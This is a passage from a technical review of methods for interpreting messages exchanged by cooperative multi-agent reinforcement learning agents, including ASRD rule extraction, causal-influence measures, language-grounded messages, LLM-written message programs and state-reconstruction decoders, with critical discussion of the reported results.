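A probe's accuracy does not show which part of a message holds the information. For messages made of symbols, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that extracts explicit rules instead. ASRD needs a set of messages and labelled attributes of what the sender saw.

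Suppose an Overseer sends 3-7-1 and 3-7-4 when the Roach is to the north, and 3-2-1 and 3-2-5 when it is to the south. ASRD groups the messages by direction and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. In both groups, these are the first two positions. If several positions qualify, ASRD records them as a combination. It then discards positions that have the same symbol across all groups, such as the initial 3. The remaining rules are that 7 in second place means north and 2 in second place means south.

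Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested ASRD on a game with ten speakers and ten listeners, in which a listener must pick the image that a speaker saw. One set of images showed two simple shapes, with the second to the right of the first, above it, or diagonally above it to either side. Listeners chose correctly only 23.5% to 36.0% of the time, depending on how the networks processed the images, and ASRD found 6 to 10 rules per speaker. In the least accurate version, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed. The other three encoded properties of the shapes, such as both being filled in. No rule described the shapes' relative positions, which helps explain why listeners did so badly. Describing a map of a battle would also require relative positions.

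The other set contained photographs of people, animals and round objects. Listeners chose correctly about 95% of the time, but the rules were less helpful. For one speaker, each rule tied a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that this language is holistic, meaning that its messages do not break down into parts with their own meanings.

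ASRD can miss a real pattern because it requires a symbol to be the same in every message of a group. For the simple shapes, Vanderplaetse and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding a speaker's rarer messages for each combination of shapes. ASRD would probably still miss codes whose symbols change meaning with context, like those that Kottur and colleagues found. It can also report a false pattern, since a few messages can share a symbol by chance and its four steps include no test for that. The algorithm cannot be applied directly to real-valued vectors, because two such messages rarely match exactly.

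### Whether the receiver uses the content

All these methods can recover information that the receiver ignores. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, they detect positive signaling but do not establish positive listening.

Messages can carry information about the sender even if the agents were not trained to put it there. In one version of their matrix games, Lowe and colleagues left the layer that produces messages at its random starting weights. The mutual information between a message and the sender's next action was still 0.171, compared with 0.202 after normal training. They also found that receivers had no use for the messages because the payoffs already made the other player's action predictable. A probe could predict that action almost as well without the message.

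Observation alone cannot show whether an agent uses the messages it receives. For example, a Roach is north or south of a Baneling with equal probability, and the Overseer always sends N or S accordingly. A Baneling that sees the Roach and ignores the message will move the same way as a blind one that follows the message.

| Roach | Message delivered | Baneling that can see | Blind Baneling |
|---|---|---|---|
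| North | N (as sent) | Goes north | Goes north |
| South | S (as sent) | Goes south | Goes south |
| North | S (altered) | Goes north | Goes south |
| South | N (altered) | Goes south | Goes north |

The two Banelings can be told apart only by altering the messages, because their records are otherwise identical. A probe reads the Roach's direction from the unaltered message with 100% accuracy in both cases. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* measures listening with a classifier that predicts the Baneling's action from the message, and such a classifier is also right every time for both. Cope and McBurney's method would not distinguish them either, since both Banelings walk straight to the Roach.

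Correlation can also fail to show that an agent is using the messages it receives. Lowe and colleagues describe a player that always announces its next move truthfully to a partner, who picks the best reply. The payoffs change at random in every round, so the best reply to a given announcement changes too. Averaged over many rounds, the announcement and the reply look unrelated, although the partner relies on the announcement every time. The same could happen with Banelings on different sides of a Roach, because they have to move in different directions when they receive the same coordinates.

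Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. It holds the situation fixed, tries each possible message $m$ in turn, and records how the receiver's action probabilities $\pi(a\mid o,m)$ change:

$$\mathrm{CIC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m')\,\pi(a\mid o,m')}\right].$$

If the analyst delivers N and S equally often, the sighted Baneling scores 0 bits and the blind one scores 1 bit. Lowe and colleagues set $p(m)$ to the sender's probability of sending $m$. This Overseer is so predictable that their choice would give 0 for both Banelings, so here the analyst has to choose the messages.

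The measure covers only the receiver's next action. A Baneling with a recurrent network could store the Roach's position and act on it several steps later. For longer tasks, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling some of the possible messages and following the behaviour of nearby agents over a limited period.

Dropping a message is simpler than altering it, but the result is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network not trained on all-zero message inputs may fail when it receives them, even if the messages never contained anything useful. To measure how much a channel helps overall, they recommend training a separate team without one. To test whether an existing team uses its messages, it is better to replace a message with a real one from another occasion.

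Zhang and Emu (2026) show how much the replacement matters in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, which studies language models that pass each other internal vectors rather than reinforcement learning in games. On school mathematics problems, a small model was 1.00 percentage point less accurate with its partner's message than with no message, and 6.17 points less accurate with a message about a different problem. The right message was therefore 5.17 points better than the wrong one, so its content was useful, but the presence of a message did slightly more harm than the content did good. The comparison with no message alone would have suggested that the channel hardly mattered. In a larger model the estimates were reversed, with the presence of a message helping and its content hurting. The tests used only 100 problems for the small model and 60 for the larger one.

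Zhang and Emu also describe a way to find out which part of a message matters. They replace the message with one from another problem, restore selected parts of the original, and measure how far the receiver returns to its original answer. An analyst could use this method to check whether the Banelings respond to the part of an Overseer's message that a probe decodes position from.

The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. When a listener has to pick out an image, as with the photographs that Vanderplaetse and colleagues used, the message is its only clue, so a high success rate is evidence that it uses the message. In the driving game, Andreas and colleagues replayed human players' moves and sent translations of the players' messages to an agent. The agent earned an average reward of 1.54 when the translations were chosen by matching beliefs and 1.35 when they were chosen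 at random, so the content of the messages affected how it drove.

The evidence from Find-Goal is less clear, because an agent can come across the goal without help. CACL teams finish sooner than teams without a channel, and Lo and colleagues suggest that this is because the messages direct teammates to the goal. But a message that meant only "found it" could also speed up the search. A direct test would be to deliver a message from an episode in which the goal was in the opposite corner and see whether the other agents head for that corner.

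## Messages made of symbols, words or named fields

Designers can limit what agents can send so that a person can read the messages directly, rather than having to decode whatever code the agents learned in training. They have tried symbols from a fixed list, English sentences, and numbers in named fields.

### Symbols from a fixed list

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of turning an agent's real-valued message into a symbol. With one-hot messages, the network outputs $b$ numbers and the agent sends the position of the largest, so there are $b$ possible messages. With bit-strings, the network outputs $b$ pairs of numbers, and each pair becomes a 0 or a 1 depending on which number is larger, so there are $2^b$ possible messages. Each receiver takes an attention-weighted sum of the messages. Agents learn what the symbols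 mean from reward alone.

How well discrete messages performed compared with real-valued vectors depended on the task. In the lever-pulling game that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used for CommNet, real-valued vectors did best. The best discrete messages were 32-bit strings, which allow about four billion messages, too many for anyone to learn. One-hot messages, with at most 256 symbols, did almost as well as the strings. In a version of predator-prey where two predators must corner each prey, 32-bit strings matched real-valued vectors, and every discrete version did much better than no messages. In a third task, where three two-legged robots carried a long package, one-hot messages did about as well as vectors and worked best with 32 symbols. With 256 symbols, the robots did worse than a team without messages.

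The researchers also let a person choose one predator's messages from a vocabulary of 16. They plotted the observations of trained agents so that similar ones lay close together, and labelled each with the message the agent had sent. For each new observation, the person found its place on the plot and picked the message that agents had usually sent for observations near it. Over 20 episodes, the team did slightly worse than when the trained network chose the messages, but better than with random messages. This suggests that the messages depend on observations regularly enough for a person to imitate them. But the person never had to work out the state from a message, so the test gives little evidence about whether people can read them.

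One-hot symbols are hard to memorise because every pair is equally different. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) use tokens that can resemble each other. An agent's network picks each token from a fixed number of vectors, called prototypes, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. In one of their games, a parent searches a 9-by-9 grid for a lost child, who can send a token. The trained child used nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid, and tokens with similar vectors tended to stand for nearby patches ($r^2\approx0.5$).

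Karten and colleagues also trained a gate to keep to a message budget by lowering the reward when agents deviated from it. They tested this in predator-prey and in Traffic Junction, where up to ten cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction without colliding.

| Messages | Traffic Junction, easy | Traffic Junction, medium | Predator-prey reward, 5×5 | Predator-prey reward, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
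| Vectors at every step | 99.3% | 99.7% | 2.25 | 7.64 |
| Tokens at every step | 99.3% | 95.9% | 2.18 | 7.13 |
| Tokens within a budget | 98.3% | 94.7% | 2.07 | 7.22 |

The loss is small, but even the tokens in a short list may not have simple meanings. In Traffic Junction, one token often stood for several places, and the cars sent the same token whether they were about to drive or brake. They also often sent a token that carried no information. Someone who had learned the whole list would know roughly where a car might be, but not what it was about to do. Kottur and colleagues found a similar problem with even smaller vocabularies. An analyst may still need a method such as ASRD to find out what the symbols mean.

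Agents can learn to refer to relative positions, which the rules ASRD found for simple shapes did not cover. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) reports over 90% accuracy for agents that had to communicate about spatial relationships.

### Two experiments with people

Karten and colleagues tested their messages in two online experiments, which are among the few in this field to include people in the team. In the first, participants played the parent and lost child game with a trained agent. The researchers recruited 106 people and excluded 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. Each participant played 20 rounds in each role, and half started as the child.

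Participants saw the tokens as numbered points on a screen and were not told what the tokens meant. When playing the child, they chose one token per round and then watched a replay of the agent's search. When playing the parent, they saw the token the agent had chosen and had up to 20 steps to find the child. One group used prototypes, arranged so that similar tokens were close together. The other group used one-hot tokens, placed at the same points in random order.

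Teams with prototypes needed 12.74 steps on average, compared with 13.64 for one-hot tokens ($p=0.017$). Most of the difference came from rounds where the person was the child and sent the message (13.09 against 14.54 steps, $p=0.001$). When the person was the parent and read the message, the difference was not significant (about 12.4 against 12.7 steps, inferred from the other averages). Karten and colleagues suggest that people keep exploring when a token misleads them, while the agent does not.

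The parent's role is closer to that of an operator monitoring a team, so the experiment is weak evidence that prototypes help people read messages. Participants made decisions faster with practice, but the number of steps did not clearly fall. The layout may also explain much of the senders' advantage, since only the prototype group could guess that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places.

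The second experiment tested whether people do better when agents send fewer messages. The researchers recruited 142 people and excluded 16 who did not finish. Each participant drove one car through Traffic Junction for 20 rounds, among five to nine cars controlled by agents. Participants saw the tokens only after a program had translated them into warning triangles on a map, which marked where other cars might be. The program also sent messages on the participant's behalf.

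| Message budget of the agents | Rounds without a collision | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% of steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

The difference in success was statistically significant ($p=0.026$), and Karten and colleagues conclude that an intermediate budget reduces mental effort. But their test treats 2,408 rounds from only 126 people as independent, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. Because the program translated the agents' code, the experiment tests how often to update a readable display, not whether people can learn the code.

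### Sentences

A message in English would need no dictionary. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) trains agents to send vectors similar to those that represent English sentences. In its method, LangGround, agents controlled by the language model GPT-4 first play the game through a text interface and send each other messages in English. This yields between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per game, each pairing an observation and an action with a sentence. An embedding model then turns each sentence into a vector of 256 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.

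The reinforcement learning agents send vectors of the same length. Training adds a penalty that pulls each message towards the sentence GPT-4 used in the same situation:

$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\left[1-\cos\big(c_t^i,\,e(o_t^i,a_t^i)\big)\right].$$

Here $L_{RL}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $c_t^i$ is agent $i$'s message, and $e(o_t^i,a_t^i)$ is the embedding of the matching sentence. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The agent gets no guidance in situations with no matching example. A person reads a message by looking up the example sentence whose embedding is closest to it.

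Li and colleagues tested LangGround on predator-prey and on a search-and-rescue game in which three agents with different tools defuse five bombs. It matched the best earlier methods in predator-prey on a 5-by-5 grid and finished faster than all of them in search and rescue, so they found no loss in performance. They think this is partly because the agents also learn useful behaviour from GPT-4's examples. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the agents stop learning the task.

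To test unfamiliar situations, Li and colleagues trained agents in predator-prey without ever placing the prey in four of the cells. They then placed it there and looked up the agents' messages. For each of these cells, the table compares the prey's real position with the position in one example message. BLEU, which measures word overlap, runs from 0 to 1 here.

| Real position | Position in the sentence | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
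|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| (1,3) | (1,3) | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| (3,1) | (3,1) | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| (3,3) | (3,3) | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Three of the sentences were right, but the first, "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture", is one cell off. Neither score reveals the mistake, since the correct sentence about (1,3) scored no higher on either measure. The wording doesn't reveal it either, because the lookup returns a fluent sentence whatever the vector contains.

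The sentence may also leave out information in the message vector. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the sentence's embedding still has a component perpendicular to that embedding, 0.6 times the vector's length. Receivers act on the vector, not the sentence, so they could respond to information that a human reader misses.

Messages resembled English much less when the examples covered fewer situations. On a 10-by-10 grid, Li and colleagues found that the similarity in situations without examples was 0.667 when examples covered 75% of situations, 0.304 at 50% and 0.188 at 25%.

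In another experiment, two trained agents worked with a GPT-4 teammate, which substituted for a person. The teammate's sentences reached the agents as embeddings, and the lookup translated the agents' vectors into English. The table shows the average number of steps to finish over 24 episodes, with standard deviations. AEComm is the method that trains messages to preserve the sender's observation.

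| Agents paired with GPT-4 | Predator-prey, sees adjacent cells | Predator-prey, sees own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| AEComm | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| No communication | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

LangGround did better than AEComm in predator-prey and worse in search and rescue. With so few episodes and so much variation, all three differences could be due to chance. The advantage over silent teams is clearer, at least when predators see only their own cell. In that setting, silent teams always ran out of time.

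In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), the messages are words. Hand-written rules describe each observation in a small language, for example stating whether a prey is to the north or the south. Agents learn to produce these descriptions as they learn the task. A receiver's network gets only the words, so a person can read the whole message. Toquebiau and colleagues report that these agents outperformed agents that communicate with learned vectors, including a variant of LangGround. The language covers only what its designer considered important, and an agent can still produce a wrong description.

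In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents send discrete symbols, and a network maps each symbol to a vector trained to be close to GPT-style example sentences, as in LangGround. This should make it possible to build a dictionary with one sentence per message, but the dictionary can be wrong in the same way as LangGround's lookup. The paper reports better performance, efficiency and interpretability than LangGround on the same two games.

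### Named fields written by a language model

Toquebiau and colleagues teach their agents with rules that need only an agent's own observation. A designer could therefore keep the rules after training and send their output directly, which would remove the risk that a network learns them imperfectly. Bae and colleagues do something similar with LMAC, in which a language model writes the rules as a Python program. They prompt the model with a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state and the observations. They instruct it to design messages that help teammates reconstruct the state and to make important information explicit. The program has no trainable parameters, and the language model is not used once the agents start to learn.

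For the StarCraft map 1o_10b_vs_1r, the first program sends 14 numbers from the Overseer to every Baneling:

- the Roach's horizontal and vertical distance from the Overseer (two numbers)
- whether the Overseer can see the Roach (one number)
- which agent sent the message (eleven numbers, one of which is 1).

The Banelings send nothing, as in the solution Wang and colleagues describe. Anyone can read the message by checking which line of the program produced each number. Retraining the agents doesn't change what the numbers mean, so an analyst who keeps the same program doesn't have to work this out again after each training run.

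A readable message can still omit something important. For example, the Roach's distance from the Overseer is of little use to a Baneling that lacks the Overseer's position. To find such gaps, Bae and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the state with and without the messages, then give the language model a summary of what each agent could recover. In one such summary, most of the listed agents could use the messages to recover the Overseer's vertical position about 98% of the time, but its horizontal position only about 60%.

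The language model revises the program twice. The first revision adds cues about the Overseer's position and recent history. The second uses feedback on how unevenly the agents recover the state, and adds a fixed reference point and labels for the units that each agent sees. Across four StarCraft maps, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the original program to 77.8% after the first revision and 82.9% after the second.

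To measure how much LMAC's messages contributed, Bae and colleagues replaced them with those of two earlier methods, TarMAC and SMS, and kept the rest of LMAC the same. In SMS, agents request only the messages they expect to be useful. On the second map, bane_vs_hM, three Banelings must explode together to kill a Hydralisk before another unit can heal it.

| Messages used in LMAC | Win rate, 1o_10b_vs_1r | Win rate, bane_vs_hM |
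|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 96.2% | 75.2% |
| SMS | 59.0% | 23.5% |
| TarMAC | 25.2% | 16.6% |

Readable messages came with a large gain in performance on these maps, and a smaller one on SMACv2, a version of the benchmark that randomises units and starting positions. In three SMACv2 scenarios, LMAC won 67.9%, 58.0% and 42.2% of battles, compared with 61.7%, 48.4% and 34.8% for QMIX without messages. The language model cost about $0.23 per run. LMAC took 8 hours 47 minutes to train on 1o_10b_vs_1r, compared with 5 hours 42 minutes for QMIX, though other communication methods took almost as long as LMAC.

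The approach requires observations whose entries already have known meanings. Bae and colleagues note that camera images would first have to be converted into objects and positions, which could introduce errors that the program would pass on. Readers also have to check the formulas behind some fields to know what they mean. In a football game, for example, the language model added fields for confidence about the ball and readiness to shoot, both of which its program calculates.

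The receivers are also harder to interpret than the messages. Each agent's network combines the fields with the agent's history into a vector of 20 numbers, and the agent chooses its action from that vector and its history. A person can read everything the Overseer sends, but finding out whether the Banelings use a field requires changing that field and watching how they act.

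## Training messages so that the state can be recovered

Instead of having a program write the messages, as in LMAC, designers can keep learned vectors and change the training, so that a decoder can recover something known from them. They do this by adding a reconstruction error to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda L_{rec},\qquad L_{rec}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(z)-y\rVert^2\right].$$

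Here $z$ is a message or a receiver's internal vector, $g$ is the decoder, and $y$ is the true value the decoder should recover. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reconstruction counts. If $y$ is the Roach's position, (4, 7), and the decoder outputs (3, 5), the error is $1^2+2^2=5$.

The decoder's error trains the network that produced $z$ as well as the decoder, whereas a probe's error trains only the probe. If the Overseer's messages lack the Roach's position, the decoder does badly, and training pushes the Overseer's network to include it. The agents also get feedback at every step, even when rewards are rare. Most designers of these methods use this feedback mainly to help the team learn, so they report wins and steps far more often than the decoder's accuracy.

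### Recovering the sender's observation

AEComm, which Lo and colleagues probed in Find-Goal, comes from Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*. Each agent sees an image of its surroundings, which a convolutional network condenses into 128 features $\phi(o)$. An autoencoder compresses the features into a short string of symbols, and its decoder tries to rebuild them from the string. Training reduces

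$$\lVert\phi(o)-\hat\phi(o)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat\phi(o)$ is the rebuilt version. The agent broadcasts the string, and its teammates receive it one step later. Each agent trains its own networks without access to the state, so two agents may use different strings for the same thing.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first column of the table, two agents each see a photograph, and each has to tell the other which of ten classes its photograph belongs to. In the second column, the agents must open a red door before a blue one. In Find-Goal, each agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, and fewer steps are better.

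| Messages | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Find-Goal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with terms that encourage signaling and listening | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Trained to preserve the observation | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

When Lin and colleagues also trained the messages for reward, the agents did worse in the first two games and about the same in Find-Goal. This fits the earlier evidence from the robot arms, where agents could use a good code but had trouble discovering one.

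The messages are still hard for a person to read. The decoder recovers 128 features that the agent's own network learned, and their meaning is no more obvious than that of the message itself. To interpret the messages in the door game, Lin and colleagues plotted about 4,096 of them and compared each cluster with the images the agents had seen. One cluster corresponded to images of an open red door and another to images with neither door in sight. Lo and colleagues' probes predicted the goal's region only somewhat better from AEComm's messages than from DIAL's.

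Lin and colleagues also note that their agents send what they see indiscriminately. In 1o_10b_vs_1r, a Baneling far from the Roach would send messages describing empty ground.

### Recovering the full state

No single observation is likely to contain the whole state, so a decoder that recovers the state has to draw on several agents' messages. MASIA, a method from Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, has every agent send its observation unchanged. An attention network $f$ combines the observations into one vector $z$, and a decoder $g$ estimates the state from it:

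$$\mathcal{L}_{ae}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(z)-s\rVert^2\right],\qquad z=f(o_1,\dots,o_n).$$

The messages are raw observations, so this loss changes only how receivers combine them. Another loss trains $z$ to predict its own values over the next few steps. Each agent then gives each entry of $z$ a weight between 0 and 1, which lets it ignore entries that aren't relevant to it.

Guan and colleagues tested the two losses in Hallway, a corridor game from Wang and colleagues in which agents must reach the goal together. Removing either loss slowed learning. With both removed, some runs of a harder version were still failing after two million samples.

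They also trained teams on fixed recordings of other teams' play, and compared MASIA with a method in which agents simply receive all their teammates' messages. On recordings of mostly mediocre play, MASIA succeeded in 81.9% of episodes of the harder version of Hallway, compared with 38.6% for the simpler method. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, the two methods did almost equally well, at 82.9% and 82.8%. Perhaps combining observations matters less there because the Overseer's observation already contains what the others need.

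The evidence about what $z$ contains is a plot of its values on the StarCraft map 1o_2r_vs_4r. While the team was searching, the vectors formed separate groups for three enemy starting positions, and these groups increasingly mixed as the battle went on. This suggests that $z$ reflects roughly where the enemies are when that matters most, but Guan and colleagues do not report how far the decoder's estimate was from each enemy's real position.

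MASIA requires every agent to receive everything its teammates see. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *M2I2*, drop this requirement. A network scores each entry of an agent's observation, and the agent sends the top 60% multiplied by their scores, with zeros in place of the rest. The decoder must still recover the full state, including parts that nobody sent. The total loss is

$$L=L_{RL}+\beta\,(L_{RC}+L_{INV}),\qquad \beta=1 .$$

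$L_{RC}$ is the squared error of the reconstructed state. $L_{INV}$ is the error of another network, which predicts all the agents' actions from the values of $z$ before and after they acted.

On three StarCraft maps, Sun and colleagues found that the scoring network and the action prediction each improved results over state reconstruction alone. Teams did better when they sent 60% of their observations than when they sent 40% or 80%. Agents also changed what they sent as a battle went on. In the first 80% of the steps, when they were mostly searching, they left out enemies' positions less than any other enemy attribute. Later they kept more information about enemies' health. A person can partly read these messages because each number is still in the place of a known field, although it has been rescaled by its score.

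Sun and colleagues also show that the reconstruction error falls quickly during training and then levels off. This is only weak evidence that the decoder locates units well, because the error is an average over every entry of the state, and a decoder can do well on entries that rarely change by always outputting their usual values.

LMAC fixes the messages before the agents start to learn, so reconstruction can affect only the receiver. Bae and colleagues train the receiver's 20-number vector to reconstruct the state from the agent's history and incoming messages. They also require that re-encoding the decoder's output gives the same vector, which discourages the vector from storing anything irrelevant to the state. As in MASIA, a good reconstruction would show that the receiver has the information, but not which message supplied it or whether the receiver observed it directly.

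### Recovering all observations without a reward

The methods so far learn their vectors together with one task, so a new task may need new training. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, first train the communication without rewards. They collect a million steps of random observations and train an autoencoder to compress all agents' observations into one vector and reconstruct them from it. They then freeze the autoencoder and train agents to act on its vector in several tasks. The vector has a fixed size, so the number of agents can vary.

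In one task, Discovery, four agents look for targets, and two of them must get close to a target to collect it. Jayalath and colleagues compared their team with one that reused communication learned in a flocking task, and with one that didn't communicate. Their team earned more reward than either of the others, and did so again in a cooking game and a pursuit game. Teams of ten using an autoencoder trained with at most three agents still did better than teams that didn't communicate, though by a smaller margin than teams of four or five.

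Jayalath and colleagues also relate the reconstruction error to lost reward. They assume that the agents' observations together determine the state, and write the estimated state as $\hat{s}=s+\varepsilon$. Let $V$ be the reward a team can expect from a given state onwards, and suppose that $V$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the state. Then

$$|V(s)-V(\hat{s})|\leq K|\varepsilon| .$$

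With $K=2$ and an error of 0.1, the two values differ by at most 0.2. The paper concludes that the loss from using an imperfect state is at most proportional to the reconstruction error.

The inequality is weak when $K$ is large, and $K$ can be very large, for example if moving the Roach slightly puts it on the other side of a cliff. The inequality also compares two states under the same policy. An agent that acts on $\hat{s}$ is still in state $s$, and it may make a new mistake at every step, so the inequality alone doesn't limit the total reward lost. The inequality is consistent with Chauhan and Bera's finding that descriptive codes can waste a narrow channel, since a narrow channel may carry too little information to keep the error in $\hat{s}$ small.

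Agents that share their observations can also use the autoencoder's error to detect unfamiliar inputs, since they can compute it without knowing the true state. Jayalath and colleagues set a threshold at the average error in pre-training plus three standard deviations. The error exceeded this threshold when they added a fourth or fifth agent to a system trained with three or fewer, and when one agent in the cooking game received random noise instead of its observation. However, familiar inputs can still lead to a wrong estimate of something that no agent observes.

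### Belief maps

BAMS, the belief-map assisted multi-agent system, produces a picture that a person can look at. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training*, designed it for predator-prey. At each step, an agent does the following:

1. A convolutional network encodes what the agent sees, which is a patch of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells.
2. An attention network weights the messages that teammates sent at the previous step and adds them up.
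3. A recurrent network combines both results with the agent's memory and updates its hidden state, a vector $h$ of 64 numbers.
4. The policy uses $h$ to choose a move and to set a gate. If the gate is open, the agent broadcasts $h$ itself as its message.
5. A decoder turns $h$ into a map of the whole grid.

The map decoder expands $h$ into a grid using transposed convolutions, which spread each number over a patch of cells. The grid has one channel each for predators, prey, obstacles and explored cells. On a 12-by-12 grid, the decoder produces $4\times12\times12=576$ values from the 64 numbers in $h$. In the true map, each value is 1 or 0, and a cell can have a 1 in several channels, for example if a predator stands on explored ground.

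If $b_t$ is the decoded map at step $t$ and $G_t$ the true one, the loss is

$$L=\alpha L_{map}+\beta L_{RL},\qquad L_{map}=\sum_t \mathrm{MSE}(G_t,b_t),$$

where MSE is the average squared difference over all values, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. A value of 0.6 in the prey's real cell adds $0.4^2=0.16$ before averaging, and a value of 0.3 in an empty cell adds 0.09. An agent that hasn't seen the prey can place it correctly only with its teammates' help, so the loss favours messages that contain the prey's position and a receiver that can extract it.

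Luo and colleagues compared BAMS with BAMS-R, the same system without the map decoder and its loss. The table shows the average number of steps until every predator reached a stationary prey, with no obstacles and a 3-by-3 view.

| System | 7×7 grid, 3 agents | 12×12 grid, 5 agents | 20×20 grid, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 12.48 | 32.90 | 73.82 |
| TarMAC | 8.79 | 22.59 | 60.72 |
| BAMS-R | 12.39 | 29.80 | 71.76 |
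| BAMS | 8.17 | 21.64 | 56.46 |

The map loss reduced the number of steps by 34% on the smallest grid, 27% on the middle one and 21% on the largest. TarMAC performed almost as well as BAMS without a map, though its agents sent messages far more often.

Part of the gain may come from how often the agents communicated. On the 12-by-12 grid, BAMS agents sent messages on 27% of steps and BAMS-R agents on only 4%. But in tests with obstacles, both sent messages on about 5% to 8% of steps, and BAMS still needed fewer steps (36.51 against 44.78 with 20 obstacles). With so few messages, some of that advantage could come from each agent better remembering what it had seen itself. The comparison shows that the map loss helps the team, but it doesn't isolate the loss's effect on messages.

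Luo and colleagues illustrate the maps with one game between five agents and their prey on the 12-by-12 grid. At the start, each agent's map placed the prey close to that agent. The Gray agent reached the prey in step 2 and sent a message. By step 3, all five prey maps had brightened around (5, 9), near the prey's real position. The maps of explored cells also brightened where Gray and Green had been, the two agents that had sent messages.

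Two other agents, Blue and Yellow, had sent nothing, yet their teammates' maps showed faint signs of exploration on the left and at the bottom. Luo and colleagues see this as a kind of mutual understanding without communication. A simpler explanation is that the decoder had learned where agents usually go. If so, part of the map is inferred from usual behavior and would be wrong if an agent behaved unusually, and someone reading the map couldn't tell that part from what the agents had reported.

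Luo and colleagues did not measure how accurate the maps were. The step counts measure the team's performance, and the maps appear only as an illustration. The map loss would be a poor measure of accuracy. On a 12-by-12 grid with one prey, a prey channel that is zero everywhere misses the prey but has an average squared error of only $1/144$, or about 0.007. A more informative measure would be how often the brightest cell contains the prey, calculated separately for agents that can see the prey and agents that rely on messages.

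*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called BEPAL, which replaces the map with a list of numbers and so no longer needs a grid. The decoder predicts agents' current positions, future movements and future rewards. The table shows the effect of removing these predictions from training, in predator-prey on a 12-by-12 grid with obstacles and in a simulated football game.

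| Training | Predator-prey, steps | Football, success |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 22.21 | 83.64% |
| Without reward prediction | 24.52 | 72.97% |
| Without motion prediction | 36.86 | 19.14% |
| Neither | 39.37 | 8.35% |

Predator-prey games ended after 40 steps, so teams without either prediction usually failed. The predictions made each training epoch about 8% longer.

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues related the decoder's accuracy to performance. Teams whose decoders predicted more accurately also tended to perform better. Averaged over the two games, the correlation was 0.55 for predicted rewards and 0.41 for predicted motion. Yet removing reward prediction did much less harm than removing motion prediction. Huang and colleagues explain that the reward predictor does nearly the same job as the critic, so both tend to be good at the same time. A correlation between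 decoding and performance therefore doesn't show that better decoding improved performance.

### The true state is needed for training

MASIA, M2I2, BAMS and BEPAL all need the true state during training. The decoder can still produce a map at execution, but nothing corrects it. If the enemy behaves differently outside the simulator, the map may become wrong without any measured error rising. Retraining would require another source of the true state, such as a camera above the whole area.

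The methods of Lin and colleagues and of Jayalath and colleagues avoid this problem because their targets are observations the agents already have. But their decoders can recover only what at least one agent has observed, so they give no estimate of a Roach that is out of every agent's sight.

### Squared error and the average position

Suppose that a Roach is in a corridor, at position 2 or position 10 with equal probability, and no message settles which. If a decoder outputs the position $g$, its expected squared error is

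$$\tfrac12(g-2)^2+\tfrac12(g-10)^2=(g-6)^2+16 .$$

The expected error is lowest, at 16, when $g=6$, but the Roach is never there. An output of 2 would be right half the time, but its expected error is 32. Training with squared error therefore teaches the decoder to output 6. In general, the best output is the average of the positions consistent with $z$, weighted by their probabilities. If the Roach were at 2 with probability 75%, the decoder would place it at 4.

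*GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic flaw in predicting a single state from limited observations. It affects decoders that output coordinates, such as those of MASIA and M2I2 in StarCraft. It matters most when nobody can see the unit, because otherwise one clear message from the Overseer would remove the ambiguity.

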